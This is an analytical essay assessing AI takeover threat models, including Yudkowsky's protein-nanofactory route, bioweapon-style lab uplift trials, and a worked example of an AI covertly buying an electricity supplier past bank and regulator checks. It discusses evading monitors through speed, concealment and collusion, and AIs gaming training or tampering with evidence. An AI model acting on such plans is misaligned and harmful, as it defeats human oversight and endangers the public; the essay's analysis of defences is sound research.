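Agents do much worse on real work than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are improving quickly, but they are still far short of 50% success on tasks that would take a person a working week. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

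Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that extrapolations of METR's results are 33 and 41 times too high for such work. Some of the gap comes from how human time is defined. METR times people who are new to the task, while a company's own staff already know the code and can be up to ten times faster. The exact ratios are uncertain because the figures he compares against are projections from a general index of AI ability, but the difference in definition is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

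METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the original paper's list of ways the tasks differ from real work, one of which is that they involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with. Few of the tasks have severe consequences for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents struggle when feedback is unclear. Most other tests in this area also have a definite goal, quick results and nobody trying to stop the system.

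Models did poorly on the work in the November update that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system pursuing a route through an institution would need a good deal of this kind of judgement, for example to decide which official to approach or whether a polite reply means no.

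Task length in human hours is also different from the number of causal links. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A difficult proof may take an expert a week but affect the outside world through one link, when somebody reads it. Ordering goods from a supplier takes five minutes but starts a much longer chain. An AI system with a horizon of a few minutes can already send the order, and other people carry out the remaining steps.

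## Whether reasoning can replace experiments and industrial infrastructure

The best-known example of the argument illustrates the second item of Yudkowsky's list, in the version that MIRI publishes. An AI system gets access to the internet and orders proteins from a company that makes them on request. It pays or persuades somebody who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to combine them. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds stronger machines that let the system do without people. These machines multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

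Yudkowsky (2008) gave an earlier version, in which the order and delivery take about a week, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week would give it about 19,000 years of thinking. Most of the week goes to waiting for people to make and deliver what it ordered. The example works at this speed only if the mind reasons well enough that it doesn't need a second delivery.

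### The links in the example

The table lists the links in general terms. The middle column shows what each link needs if the system's designs work the first time, as Yudkowsky supposes. The last column shows what each link needs if the system predicts well but not perfectly.

| Link | If the designs work first time | If some designs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Get access to the internet | Cooperation, or a lapse by the people in charge | The same |
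| Design molecules that form a working device | Prediction alone | Prediction and experiments |
| Have a company make and deliver them | Cooperation, once | Cooperation for every new version |
| Have somebody combine them | Cooperation from one person | Cooperation from a laboratory |
| Have the device build stronger machines | Prediction alone | Prediction and many experiments |
| Have the machines multiply and spread | Prediction alone | Experiments outdoors, where people may notice |
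| Have them all act together | Prediction alone | More experiments outdoors |

A capable system could probably manage the links that need human cooperation, since companies fill orders every day and AI systems are already persuasive. The four links that Yudkowsky leaves to prediction are the difficult ones.

The system also loses contact with the device once somebody has combined the materials. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* points out that the device would need an internet connection before the AI could direct it, and that building such a connection out of cells would take a lot of research. The system could instead build all the instructions into the device, as in a seed, but then it couldn't use feedback to correct errors during the least familiar part of the process.

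### What AlphaFold shows

Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem without planet-sized computers. The problem is to predict a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts many of these shapes about as accurately as experiments can measure them. Yudkowsky says he has heard this objection less since then.

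He is right about this objection. AlphaFold learned regularities that let it predict protein structures without simulating the folding in detail, which the critics had assumed would be necessary. Other calculations that look infeasible may also have shortcuts that nobody has found yet.

But AlphaFold learned those regularities from well over 100,000 structures that took people decades to measure, along with comparisons between related proteins in different species. It replaced future experiments by making better use of this existing data. No comparable data exist for a microscopic factory, because nobody has built one. The factory's designer would also need to know much more than the shapes of its parts, including how they move, what they stick to and what happens when one breaks.

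A much more intelligent system might need far less data. Yudkowsky argues in the first item of his list that a system could in theory learn a great deal from little evidence, since each bit of new information can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities. Thirty well-chosen bits could pick out one design from a billion. This is a good reason to expect an advanced system to learn more from existing records than people have, but only if the records contain the right information. If two theories about an untested material agree about every experiment anyone has done, reasoning alone can't show which is correct.

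### Computing chemistry from first principles

A system could try to calculate the missing information from the laws of physics. The equation that governs electrons is well known, but solving it exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest systems. The basic unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. If each electron can be at any of 1,000 points on a coarse grid, an exact description needs a number for each of 10^84 possible arrangements, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

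Physicists therefore use approximations, but these also take much longer as the number of electrons grows. Suppose one method's running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and it takes one minute for 100 electrons. For 10,000 electrons, roughly the number in a small protein, it would take almost two years. A more accurate method, whose running time grows with the fourth power, might take 100 minutes for 100 electrons and 19,000 years for 10,000. With this second method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about six times as many electrons in the same time.

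In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal concludes that advances in theory will not make experiments unnecessary. Machine learning speeds up some of the calculations, and titotal expects this to allow more and somewhat better ones, which will still need to be checked by experiment.

One reply is that a superintelligence would find better approximations. It might, as AlphaFold did for protein folding, but success with one problem is weak evidence of how much room for improvement there is in another. I think a stronger reply is that an optimiser can pick parts that are easy to predict, like the pinball player who avoids the discs, and leave wide margins for error. Engineers design bridges this way, without calculating the paths of electrons.

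They can do so because somebody has measured the strength of steel. Margins also have to be wide enough for the errors that actually occur, which people usually learn about from failures. The limits of computation therefore make it unlikely that a design far from anything tested would work the first time, and each of the four links that rely on prediction needs such a design. These limits don't show that an AI couldn't design a revolutionary technology.

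### The attempt to build with diamond

Yudkowsky's machines are "diamondoid", meaning they have strong, diamond-like structures. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes the nanofactories he envisions as programmable machines, perhaps the size of a desktop. They would make objects from a data file, as a 3D printer does with plastic, by guiding reactive molecules into place.

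The Nanofactory Collaboration tried to develop this in the early 2000s. According to titotal, it planned to have working methods for assembling complex structures in large quantities by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its first task was to use a tiny tool to deposit two carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

Even this was hard in simulation. At that scale, a tool has to form a chemical bond with whatever it carries, then break that bond after attaching the load to a surface. In the calculations, pulling the tool away could easily bring the carbon atoms with it. In one set of simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, though titotal doubts this result.

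One experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project and gave up on diamond after ten months. The diamond surface proved so hard to image that the researchers could not have told whether they had placed the atoms correctly. Years of calculations about the best tool for diamond had not prepared anybody for this problem. The team moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and used a tool tip to flip a mechanical switch on its surface.

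Chemists have also questioned the basic idea of a nanofactory. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *grey goo is unlikely*, controlling a reaction atom by atom requires a large, complicated group of other atoms around it, "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes are proteins that speed up reactions in living things, so on this view a working nanofactory would resemble a biological system much more than a miniature car plant.

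Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use biology as evidence for their view. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that every living thing depends on ribosomes, natural factories that build proteins from instructions. Ribosomes can also make non-protein materials, such as bone, by first making proteins that put the other materials in place. These examples prove that molecular factories can exist and that a factory made of soft materials can build hard ones. They do not support the idea that somebody could design a new factory without trial and error, because evolution needed billions of years of trial and error to produce the existing ones.

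At the present rate of research, titotal expects that it would take at least 60 years for anyone to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, if anyone ever does. One commenter objected that this estimate applies much more to human researchers than to the superintelligence Yudkowsky has in mind. The objection is partly right, since titotal's analysis covers about the next ten years and assumes that no AI rapidly improves itself. The Nottingham project was also small and short of money. But the team was stopped by a lack of information about a physical surface, and a cleverer team in the same laboratory would have lacked it too.

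### How much one failed example matters

Yudkowsky calls the example his lower bound, meaning a real superintelligence would do at least this well and probably find something better. Many of his readers take it as one possibility among many. In the discussion of *For FAI*, a commenter says there are a dozen powerful technologies an AI might use, so it would have a good chance of achieving at least one.

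The arithmetic is correct if the options are independent. Twelve routes that each have a 10% chance of working give a 72% chance that at least one works. But if all twelve need an untested design to work first time, and there is only a 10% chance that any system could manage that, the chance that at least one works is at most 10%. Another route of the same kind wouldn't raise that limit, but one that uses existing technology would, because it doesn't depend on an untested design.

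In the comments on titotal's post, readers compared the argument to a prediction that a resourceful saboteur will sink a ship. Asked how, the forecaster suggests exploding the boilers, but an engineer shows that the boilers are safe. Some readers held that the forecast should hardly change because the boilers were only an illustration, while others held that people choose the clearest examples they can find, so the failure of one should lower confidence at least a little.

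When a forecaster's example fails, how far your confidence in the general claim should fall depends on how carefully the forecaster chose the example. Suppose you are 50% confident that reasoning alone can produce overwhelming technology. You give Yudkowsky's leading example a 60% chance of surviving scrutiny if that claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. Learning that the example fails should lower your confidence to 31%. If you thought he had picked the example rather casually, you might give it only a 20% chance of surviving even if the claim is true, and your confidence should then fall only to 47%. Yudkowsky has used this example for many years and calls it a lower bound, so the larger fall seems more appropriate.

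*Set Sail For Fail?*, by Nintil, objects to the axiom that an AI will always find a way. Yudkowsky's comparison with people from the past who couldn't understand an air conditioner works because those people didn't know the relevant physics. Nintil argues that we roughly know the laws of physics, so we can foresee the main steps an AI would take, even if not the details. This argument goes a little too far. Calculations that are too hard for an AI are also too hard for us, so we can't deduce from the laws of physics that no surprising technology exists.

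### Replacing one long prediction with many short ones

An AI that can't rely on getting its first design right can run experiments and correct its mistakes. Suppose a device depends on thirty design choices with two options each, and the AI predicts the right option 90% of the time. If it builds the whole device once, it has a 4% chance of getting all thirty right. If it can test each choice separately, about three will fail, and it can correct those and test them again.

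How long testing takes depends on whether the system can run the tests at the same time. The table uses an assumed length of two weeks for each round of testing.

| Method | Tests | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build once and hope (4% chance of success) | 1 | 1 | 2 weeks |
| Test all the choices separately, then correct the failures | About 33 | 2 | 4 weeks |
| Test the choices one after another | About 33 | About 33 | 66 weeks |
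| Test ten choices at a time, in every combination | 3,072 | 3 | 6 weeks |
| Test every possible device at once | 1.07 billion | 1 | 2 weeks |

The third method applies when nobody can test a part until the parts before it work, which is common in biology and engineering. Thinking faster saves almost nothing in that case, because the system spends the 66 weeks waiting for results. Similarly, if a ten-year project is nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, a system that thinks a million times faster still needs a year.

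Automated laboratories make the fourth method practical. A robot can run a thousand tests in one round, more than a human team could handle, so a few large batches can replace a long series of tests. The robot can't make the cells grow any faster, so the number of rounds is a better guide than the number of tests to how much time automation can save. Testing in large batches uses about ninety times as much material as testing one choice after another. It also requires a measurement that shows when a batch contains a success, which the Nottingham team lacked.

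titotal accepts that automated experiments might remove many of the delays that people cause, such as ordering parts and preparing samples, but notes that somebody would first have to build the laboratory, without help from the nanotechnology it is meant to produce. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. People build automated laboratories for their own research, so an AI might only have to book time in one. A commenter on titotal's post added that a patient system could put up with delays of weeks or months if nobody noticed what it was doing.

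*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that disguising the experiments won't help an optimiser much in the short term, because data about nanomachines come only from experiments on nanomachines. This is a good reply to the idea of hiding the work inside unrelated research, but it overlooks the possibility that people will do the research openly. Building with DNA is already an active field, and one team has used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. Yudkowsky's own list of dangerous situations includes a system that people have explicitly authorised to build nanotechnology. Such a system would have laboratories, funding and willing staff, and would have to hide only its intentions.

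Yudkowsky accepts that some tasks don't allow many failed attempts. In the eleventh item of his list, he says that a million training runs that fail to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so a system that builds it must be able to apply what it has learned far outside its training. He also says that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at a worldwide operation, because people would notice. He uses both points to show how hard alignment is, but they apply equally to an AI trying to carry out its own plan.

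### Novices in a real laboratory

Someone also has to do the physical work, and instructions from an AI may not be enough if that person has no experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI systems. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters.

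The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% did (4 of 77), compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (5 of 76). This difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

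The AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the later tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of participants with AI reached the step. By combining the results statistically, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

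Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It gives some evidence against a very large effect from these models, but it can't show that AI makes no difference.

In one of the tasks, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices had no way of knowing they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching somebody do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it. People who used the AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never sent it a photograph of their work. The models could easily have been more useful if participants had shown them more of their work, because they would have had more feedback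 on what went wrong.

Hong and colleagues also made the route easier than a real one by providing a fully equipped laboratory, leaving out buying materials and setting up equipment, and not requiring participants to combine the tasks into a continuous process. But the models dated from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably more capable. An AI pursuing its own plan could also hire experienced people instead of relying on novices. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a future system could do. It does make one of Yudkowsky's links look less simple, because "somebody combines the materials" is a single step only if the materials are very forgiving or the person is skilled.

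### Doing without the supply chain

Even if the system gets through all of this, it still runs on chips in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and making more chips takes specialised machines from companies with long supply chains. A system that got rid of people too early would soon stop working. Yudkowsky's second item addresses this problem, since it concerns capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". In his example, nanotechnology has to overpower people and then replace everything they did for the AI.

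The second job is much larger. Even the desktop nanofactory that the Nanofactory Collaboration proposed would have needed simple chemicals, electrical power and cooling. Yudkowsky's machines would avoid this by running on sunlight and building themselves from elements in the air, but they would still have to make and maintain computers good enough to run the AI.

How long an AI needs people therefore depends largely on how fast a replacement for their industry can grow. One tonne of self-copying equipment becomes a billion tonnes after thirty doublings, which takes a month if the equipment doubles every day and thirty years if it doubles every year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double once, but some bacteria double in less than an hour. The example needs machines that grow almost as fast as bacteria and can also do the work of a chip factory. Nobody has shown that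 such machines are impossible, but nature provides an example only of the fast growth.

The Spectator reports that Yudkowsky and Soares's book accepts that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. The disagreement is mainly about how long that period would last and whether it would make people safer. An AI that depends on people doesn't have to obey them. It could make itself useful for years while people built, for their own profit, the robots and power stations it needed. This route is much longer than the one through the beaker, but people already want to carry out most of the steps, and the AI would see the result of each before attempting the next.

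Nintil argues that an AI could be dangerous without any new science. Even if advanced nanotechnology were impossible and the AI could manipulate people no better than the best human con artist, it would still have speed, a perfect memory and better planning, and could start by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet. What it could do would depend heavily on its surroundings. The same system in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and in seventeenth-century London it might not do much more.

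Nintil imagines an AI whose goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable, and depending on people restrains such an AI much less than it would restrain most others. Most objectives require ongoing work, so an AI pursuing one has a practical reason to keep the power stations staffed until it can run them itself. An AI that only wants to destroy needs its supply chain to last just until the damage is done.

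## Whether foresight wins against people who have good tools

When a route runs through people and institutions, an optimiser has to allow for their reactions as well as the direct effects of its actions. A bank that suspects fraud, for example, can freeze the account. Many of those who expect a superintelligence to win such a contest argue from chess. Spectators can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, though hardly any of them could predict the grandmaster's moves. They argue that people could likewise be confident that a superintelligence would beat them without knowing how. On this view, refuting one proposed route, such as the microscopic factory, shows very little.

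### Why the chess prediction is safe

Chess ratings turn the prediction into a number. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 200-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.76, and a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91. The formula works because players earn their ratings in many earlier games under the same rules. Several conditions that make it reliable are missing or weaker when an AI system competes with people over something in the real world.

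| Condition | In chess | Between an AI system and people |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | People can close accounts, change laws and cut the power, and the system can look for loopholes |
| Information | Both players see the whole board | Each side can hide things from the other |
| Record | Very many rated games | Some tests and incidents, but no attempted takeover |
| Starting position | Almost equal | People begin with nearly all the money, weapons and power stations |
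| Outside help | Banned | People can use AI tools |

These differences don't all favour people. Hidden information could help an AI system that knows more about its makers than they know about it. Skill can also overcome a fairly large handicap. A top chess program that starts a pawn down still beats nearly every human player, but one that starts with only its king can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

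In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since the release of AlphaZero, a much stronger program, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. But a person can still avoid losing to AlphaZero by copying the moves of an equally strong program. Outside chess, people's chances may similarly depend on having tools that are as capable as their opponent and that they can trust.

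### Long-term planners and short-term tools

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that people with AI tools could compete with an AI that can plan over years. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass today's humans in many fields and that somebody may build such a long-term planner. But they think the relevant contest is between that system and future humans who have AI tools.

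These tools would have short-term goals, meaning goals whose results people can judge on their own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but doubt that the AI chief executive would have much of an advantage over the human one.

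Their main reason is that the future becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Suppose the simple rule is right about half of all yes-or-no questions, while the best possible forecaster is right 90% of the time a month ahead, 70% a year ahead and 52% ten years ahead. Then intelligence can add at most 40 percentage points of accuracy at a month, 20 at a year and two at ten years. A superintelligence would therefore be almost as likely as anyone else to mispredict the course of an elaborate plan that depends on ten years of moves and countermoves.

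Barak and Edelman also expect long-term planning to be hard to learn. A chess program chooses from a limited set of legal moves, and in training it can return to a position and try another move, which is impossible in the real world. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a fifty-action task, and each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 194 earns the reward. This argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2022, because agents now work towards a single goal for days, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. However, they can usually see within seconds whether a command has worked.

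### The Swedish conscripts

Barak and Edelman argue that long-term decisions depend less on this kind of intelligence. As evidence, they use a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that reports cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests for men who later entered various occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the general average |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
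| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. The heads of the largest firms earned about three times as much as doctors despite scoring lower.

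This is weak evidence about AI. The gap between large-firm heads and lawyers is only 0.1 points. Scores among heads of firms rise with the size of the firm, and running a large firm presumably involves longer plans and more people. Medical schools also select partly by academic results, so doctors would have high scores even if their work didn't require them.

More importantly, the average scores of all these occupations lie within one standard deviation of each other. They may show that a slightly cleverer mayor is not much better at the job, but they are almost no evidence of how well a mind far outside the human range would do.

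### How much a small advantage is worth

Heninger and Johnson, on their AI Impacts page, accept part of the argument but correct its description of skill. Performing as well as possible in a chaotic system may still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply. But the marginal benefit of intelligence falls, so each further increase improves the result less. In the example above, somebody might need to be a genius to gain the last two percentage points. Heninger and Johnson add that if chief executives need charisma as well, and firms have to give up some intelligence to get it, this would also explain the Swedish scores.

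Their correction matters because a small advantage can add up if a system can use it repeatedly. A casino can't predict any single spin of a roulette wheel, but on a wheel with one zero it keeps an average of about 2.7% of the money staked on even-money bets. After 10,000 bets of £1, it is more than 99% likely to be ahead. The casino needs no long-term strategy for this, so here too a spectator can predict the winner without predicting individual spins.

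One critic of Barak and Edelman argues that the effects of a good decision eventually disappear into the noise in a system that keeps returning to the same range of states, as the weather does, but that wealth and technology can grow for centuries without returning to their old level. An AI system that made slightly better investments every month could therefore become much richer than its rivals without predicting anything more than a month ahead. If they started level and it gained 0.5% on them each month, it would have 82% more than they did after ten years. But people can stop dealing with a company that keeps winning, and governments can tax it, regulate it or break it up.

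Another critic replies that an AI system with no advantage in long-term planning would avoid plans that need it and choose a short route using engineering or hacking, where Barak and Edelman agree that AI will be very strong. An optimiser would choose this way, but that doesn't settle who would win, because these are also the fields where AI tools would help people most.

Those tools might not be good enough. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people write much more software that is formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet its specification. But such a proof holds only if its assumptions about the hardware are true, and somebody has to specify exactly what the software must never do. Nobody can write a similar proof for a hospital's defences against disease. Defenders might gain more by using AI to find and fix weaknesses, though they would be racing attackers to find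 them first.

### Long-term goals that nobody asked for

Barak and Edelman think that one AI system with long-term goals would not be enough to cause the scenario they call loss of control. Systems with long-term goals would have to be the only powerful ones in several important fields, since otherwise people could rely on equally powerful tools without such goals. Critics of their essay describe two ways in which systems trained only on short tasks might acquire long-term goals anyway.

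In the first case, a system already has, perhaps by accident, a goal that extends beyond its training. If it understands that developers will alter systems that perform badly, it has a reason to do well on every short task to keep this goal. Training rewards the performance, so it can't distinguish the system from one that cares only about the task.

The second mechanism begins with systems that tamper with the evidence used to judge them, for example by deleting complaints about their code. Developers discover some of this weeks later and train against it. This training might make the systems honest, or it might favour systems that plan far enough ahead to avoid discovery for longer. In 2022, the critic who described both mechanisms guessed there was a 25% chance that the first mechanism would become a serious problem that resists simple fixes, and a 40% chance that tampering would become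 a significant one.

Barak and Edelman reply that a long-term goal will emerge consistently only if it is related to what training rewards. They point to GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word or word fragment in human writing. If it had been maximising its total score over a long text of its own, it could have written "blah" several times, scoring poorly at first, and then scored well by repeating the word for ever. It didn't, because training had rewarded each prediction separately. They also argue that long-term goals would have to emerge nearly every time, since people could use any system that lacked them.

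This last argument assumes that people can tell which systems lack long-term goals. If nine in ten systems are safe to use as tools but the unsafe ones behave identically in tests, a defender who picks seven has a 52% chance of including at least one unsafe system. GPT-3 is also a poor guide to current agents, because developers train those agents partly on the results of whole tasks.

### Power and intelligence

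Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also dispute the chess analogy in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think debates about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. In their view, people get most of their power from knowledge and tools. Our brains are hardly different from those of our distant ancestors, but we can change the planet's climate.

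In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path to catastrophe into two steps. Greater capability may lead an AI system to gain more power, and greater power may lead to loss of control. They expect capability to keep rising, and want to prevent it from turning into dangerous amounts of power. Their proposals include giving systems only the access they need, making actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because either that person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

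Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI could be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. They regard chess as unusual because it depends on fast calculation. For other tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools to do the fast part and keep control of the whole. This argument is persuasive for reactors, whose physics people understand, but less persuasive for an opponent that looks for whatever the tools fail to cover.

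They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they believe people already forecast almost as well as the randomness of events allows. Forecasting contests can test this prediction. They expect no meaningful AI advantage in persuading people to act against their own interests either. The persuasion trials of 2026 barely tested that, since participants risked at most £1.

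### Forecasting contests in 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores for the AI team, where zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score per question against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
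| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 94% of the time. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer ranking, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

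In September an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, its developer spent less than 150 hours on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared several systems with superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been exceptionally accurate. It found no statistically significant difference between the best systems and the superforecasters, but the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.

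In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work and update in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but teamwork probably does make people more accurate. It also suspects that some systems mostly copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that by 11 August, after a correction for testing so many at once, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price it was given. The 527 include the superforecasters' median forecast, so the finding is no evidence that people do better.

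Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. If people are close to the limit of what anyone can forecast, AI scores should level off around those of the best teams. If the AI systems keep improving at roughly their recent rate, they will soon be clearly ahead. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to favour either possibility.

The Metaculus results come fairly close to the contest Barak and Edelman consider fair, because many human forecasters use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's findings and other research, cites a trial in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made people 24% to 28% more accurate. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, identifies speed and capacity as AI's main advantage. A system can do in half an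 hour research that would take him a week. This suggests speed matters in more fields than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, since a forecaster who can't finish the research has to guess.

These contests provide little evidence about plans that take years, because the questions in the Metaculus Cup cover about four months. In a 2015 study, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, which suggests that skill can considerably extend how far ahead people can forecast. Skill probably still helps beyond 300 days, at least for questions of that kind. Nobody has rigorously tested whether AI systems can forecast even further ahead.

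A planner also has to predict what would happen if it took a certain action, whereas most contest questions ask only what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Even a good answer may not show whether the win would cause the crash, because a weak economy could make both more likely. To test causal forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change exactly one thing.

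Defenders who are good at predicting elections may still prepare for a weaker AI opponent than the one they meet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

### A plan that meets two checks

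Suppose an AI system plans to take control of a small electricity supplier by buying its shares through front companies. The plan has twenty links, each of which works 99% of the time unless somebody intervenes. A bank checks the payments after the fifth link, and a regulator checks the purchase after the fifteenth. Each notices something wrong half the time. When one of them does notice, it manages to stop the plan 80% of the time. The plan therefore gets past each check with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and its overall chance of success is

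0.99^20 × 0.6² = 0.29.

The table shows how this changes with different attackers and defenders.

| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 82% |
| The bank and the regulator check as described | 29% |
| The system also makes no mistakes in its own links | 36% |
| It acts so fast that defenders stop it in only 40% of the cases they notice | 52% |
| It hides so well that each check notices only 10% of the time | 69% |
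| It makes five independent attempts and needs one success | 83% |
| It makes five attempts, and if the bank notices any, the regulator notices all | 42% |
| Better tools let each check notice 90% of the time | 6% |

Better execution of the planned steps adds only seven percentage points, because most of the risk comes from the defenders. Speed and concealment help much more. The system could use foresight to achieve either, for example by working out what the bank looks for, but it would only need to predict the bank's next reaction, not the next ten years.

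Making several attempts also helps the system, but much less if the defenders warn each other. With five attempts, there is a 96% chance that the bank notices at least one. If it then warns the regulator, the system's overall chance of success falls from 83% to 42%, which is still better than the 29% for a single attempt. Defenders can often share a warning with little effort, and they may act on it long before a second attempt reaches them.

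Better tools, the defenders' equivalent of better foresight, on their own cut the plan's success rate from 29% to 6%. But against the fast system, the same tools cut it only from 52% to about a third, because the defenders notice the plan but don't stop it in time. In July 2026, Hugging Face took roughly two days to cut off all the agents attacking it. Defenders facing such attackers need automatic responses as well as better detection. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading before anyone knows what is wrong.

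The calculation also assumes that the defenders can trust their tools. If the bank's detection software is a copy of the system it is meant to detect, it may notice the plan and not raise an alarm, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face helped each other. The bank could reduce this risk by also using simpler software or a model from another developer, though different models might share the same tendency.

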